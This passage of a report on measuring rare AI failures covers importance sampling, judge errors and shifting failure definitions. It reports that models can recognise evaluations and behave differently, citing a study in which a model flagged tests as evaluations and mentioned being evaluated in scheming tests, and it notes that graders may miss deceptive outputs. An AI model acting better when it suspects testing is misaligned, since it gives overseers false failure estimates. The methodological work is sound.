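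The estimate will be wrong if the tester uses synthetic prompts in place of real ones and the model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and the model fails on 2% of those, so the true failure rate is two in a million. If the model recognises 90% of the synthetic versions and behaves perfectly on those, it will fail on only 0.2% of the tests. The weights correct for how often dangerous prompts occur, but not for the change in behaviour, so the estimate will be 0.2 in a million. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Sampling from an altered version of the model would not help either, because the importance weights still depend on how the original model responds to the synthetic prompt.

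Models can easily recognise many existing tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones. These tests often had a recognisable format, such as exam-style questions, so the result does not show that the model could detect a careful imitation of a user's prompt.

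Even when nobody asked, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers' or users' wishes), but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

Agents are harder to test with real prompts, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. They showed a separate model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. A more capable model might notice differences that this one missed.

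For chat, it is safest to oversample logged prompts instead of writing new ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also recommend using real conversations to complement handwritten tests, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. A million ordinary outputs then contain about one real failure and 100 false alarms. The measured rate is 101 in a million, about 100 times too high.

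Reweighting does not fix this. It recovers the rate at which the judge would flag outputs under the target distribution, so it restores the judge's errors in their natural proportion along with the real failures. The same judge can be quite adequate for common failures:

| True failure rate | Rate according to the judge | Share of flagged outputs that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 in a million | 91% |
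| 1 in 10,000 | 200 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 110 in a million | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 101 in a million | 1% |

The first row resembles content moderation today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that around 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook are correct.

In principle, a tester can subtract the false alarms. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction,

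true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

where f is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags and r is the share of real failures that it catches. But if the tester knows only that f lies between 99 and 101 in a million, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to two in a million. Measuring f to within 1% would take about 100 million outputs that the tester already knows to be harmless. Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and to monitor the judge's error rates separately.

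Having people check the flagged outputs, starting with those that have the largest weights, is more practical. In the two-group example, a run includes 500 ordinary prompts. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, about 95% of runs contain no false alarm from that group, and the estimate stays near two in a million. Most of the other runs contain one, and its weight of nearly 2 adds about 2,000 in a million to the estimate. Judging by the weights alone, such a run looks exactly like the one that found the hidden phrase. A person who reads the response can tell whether the judge made a mistake or the response is the first sign of an unknown kind of failure.

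If there are too many flagged outputs to read, the tester can sample them in proportion to their weights. The fraction of the sample that are false alarms estimates how much of the measured rate is false. Reviewers also make mistakes. If the true rate is one in a million and there are 100 false alarms per million outputs, a reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms adds one per million, which doubles the estimate.

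Checking flagged outputs cannot reveal failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the estimate will be 40% too low even after people remove every false alarm. To find the rest, people have to read outputs that the judge passed.

For known dangers, the biased sample makes it practical for a person to look for failures the judge missed. The 500 dangerous prompts in the example produce about ten failures. This judge would flag six, and a person who read the other 494 responses would find about four more. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a similar use of stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups, to estimate how many violations a platform misses. In ordinary traffic, missed failures may be so rare that a person would have to read millions of responses to find one.

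Comparing a forecast with later traffic does not test the judge if the same judge grades both. OpenAI's graders could have missed half of all deceptive responses both before and after release, and the forecasts would still have looked accurate. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning, which might be harder to follow in future models.

### When the definition of failure changes

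Replacing or retraining a judge changes the failure rate even if the model and its users stay the same. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better training and procedures for the people who label its samples. It had reported a similar apparent increase two quarters earlier, in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and said then that views of such content had not actually increased.

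Developers also change their rules on purpose. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the company stopped classifying some cruel and insensitive posts as hate speech in 2020 and revised its earlier figures. A tester who has stored the sampled responses can have a judge regrade them under a new definition, but a sample biased towards the old definition may contain too few of the newly included failures.

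Liu and colleagues also tested their other methods on a steered model's stories at lower toxicity thresholds. They set up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples for the lower thresholds. The table gives the error of the average estimate compared with about a million ordinary samples. The last column covers four versions of the weighted ensemble, which differ in how they group partial stories.

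| Toxicity threshold | Reference rate per million | Twisted sampling | Steered model | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 44 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 0.6–14.4% |
| 4.5 | 66 | 16.0% | 20.2% | 0.7–5.5% |
| 4 | 122 | 37.3% | 36.1% | 0.8–3.5% |
| 3 (widest) | 289 | 60.9% | 58.1% | 1.2–14.1% |

Under the widest definition of failure, which includes six to seven times as many stories as the original, both biased methods gave estimates about 60% too low. Liu and colleagues prove that a perfect biased distribution for the original definition would never produce the stories that the wider definition adds, whereas the weighted ensemble's estimates stay unbiased under any definition.

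The reference contains about 300 toxic stories at the widest threshold, so it is accurate to about 6%. The errors of 1% or 2% are therefore too small to rank the versions of the weighted ensemble, but noise in the reference cannot explain an error of 60%. The test used one prompt and one scale of toxicity. A definition of failure unrelated to toxicity, such as revealing private information, might leave even the weighted ensemble with very few relevant samples.

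Narrowing a definition causes less trouble, because a sample that covers the broad definition also covers the narrower one, though perhaps with only a few failures. A tester who expects the definition to change can therefore bias the sampling towards the broadest definition likely to matter, and store every response, including those the judge passed, with its weight.
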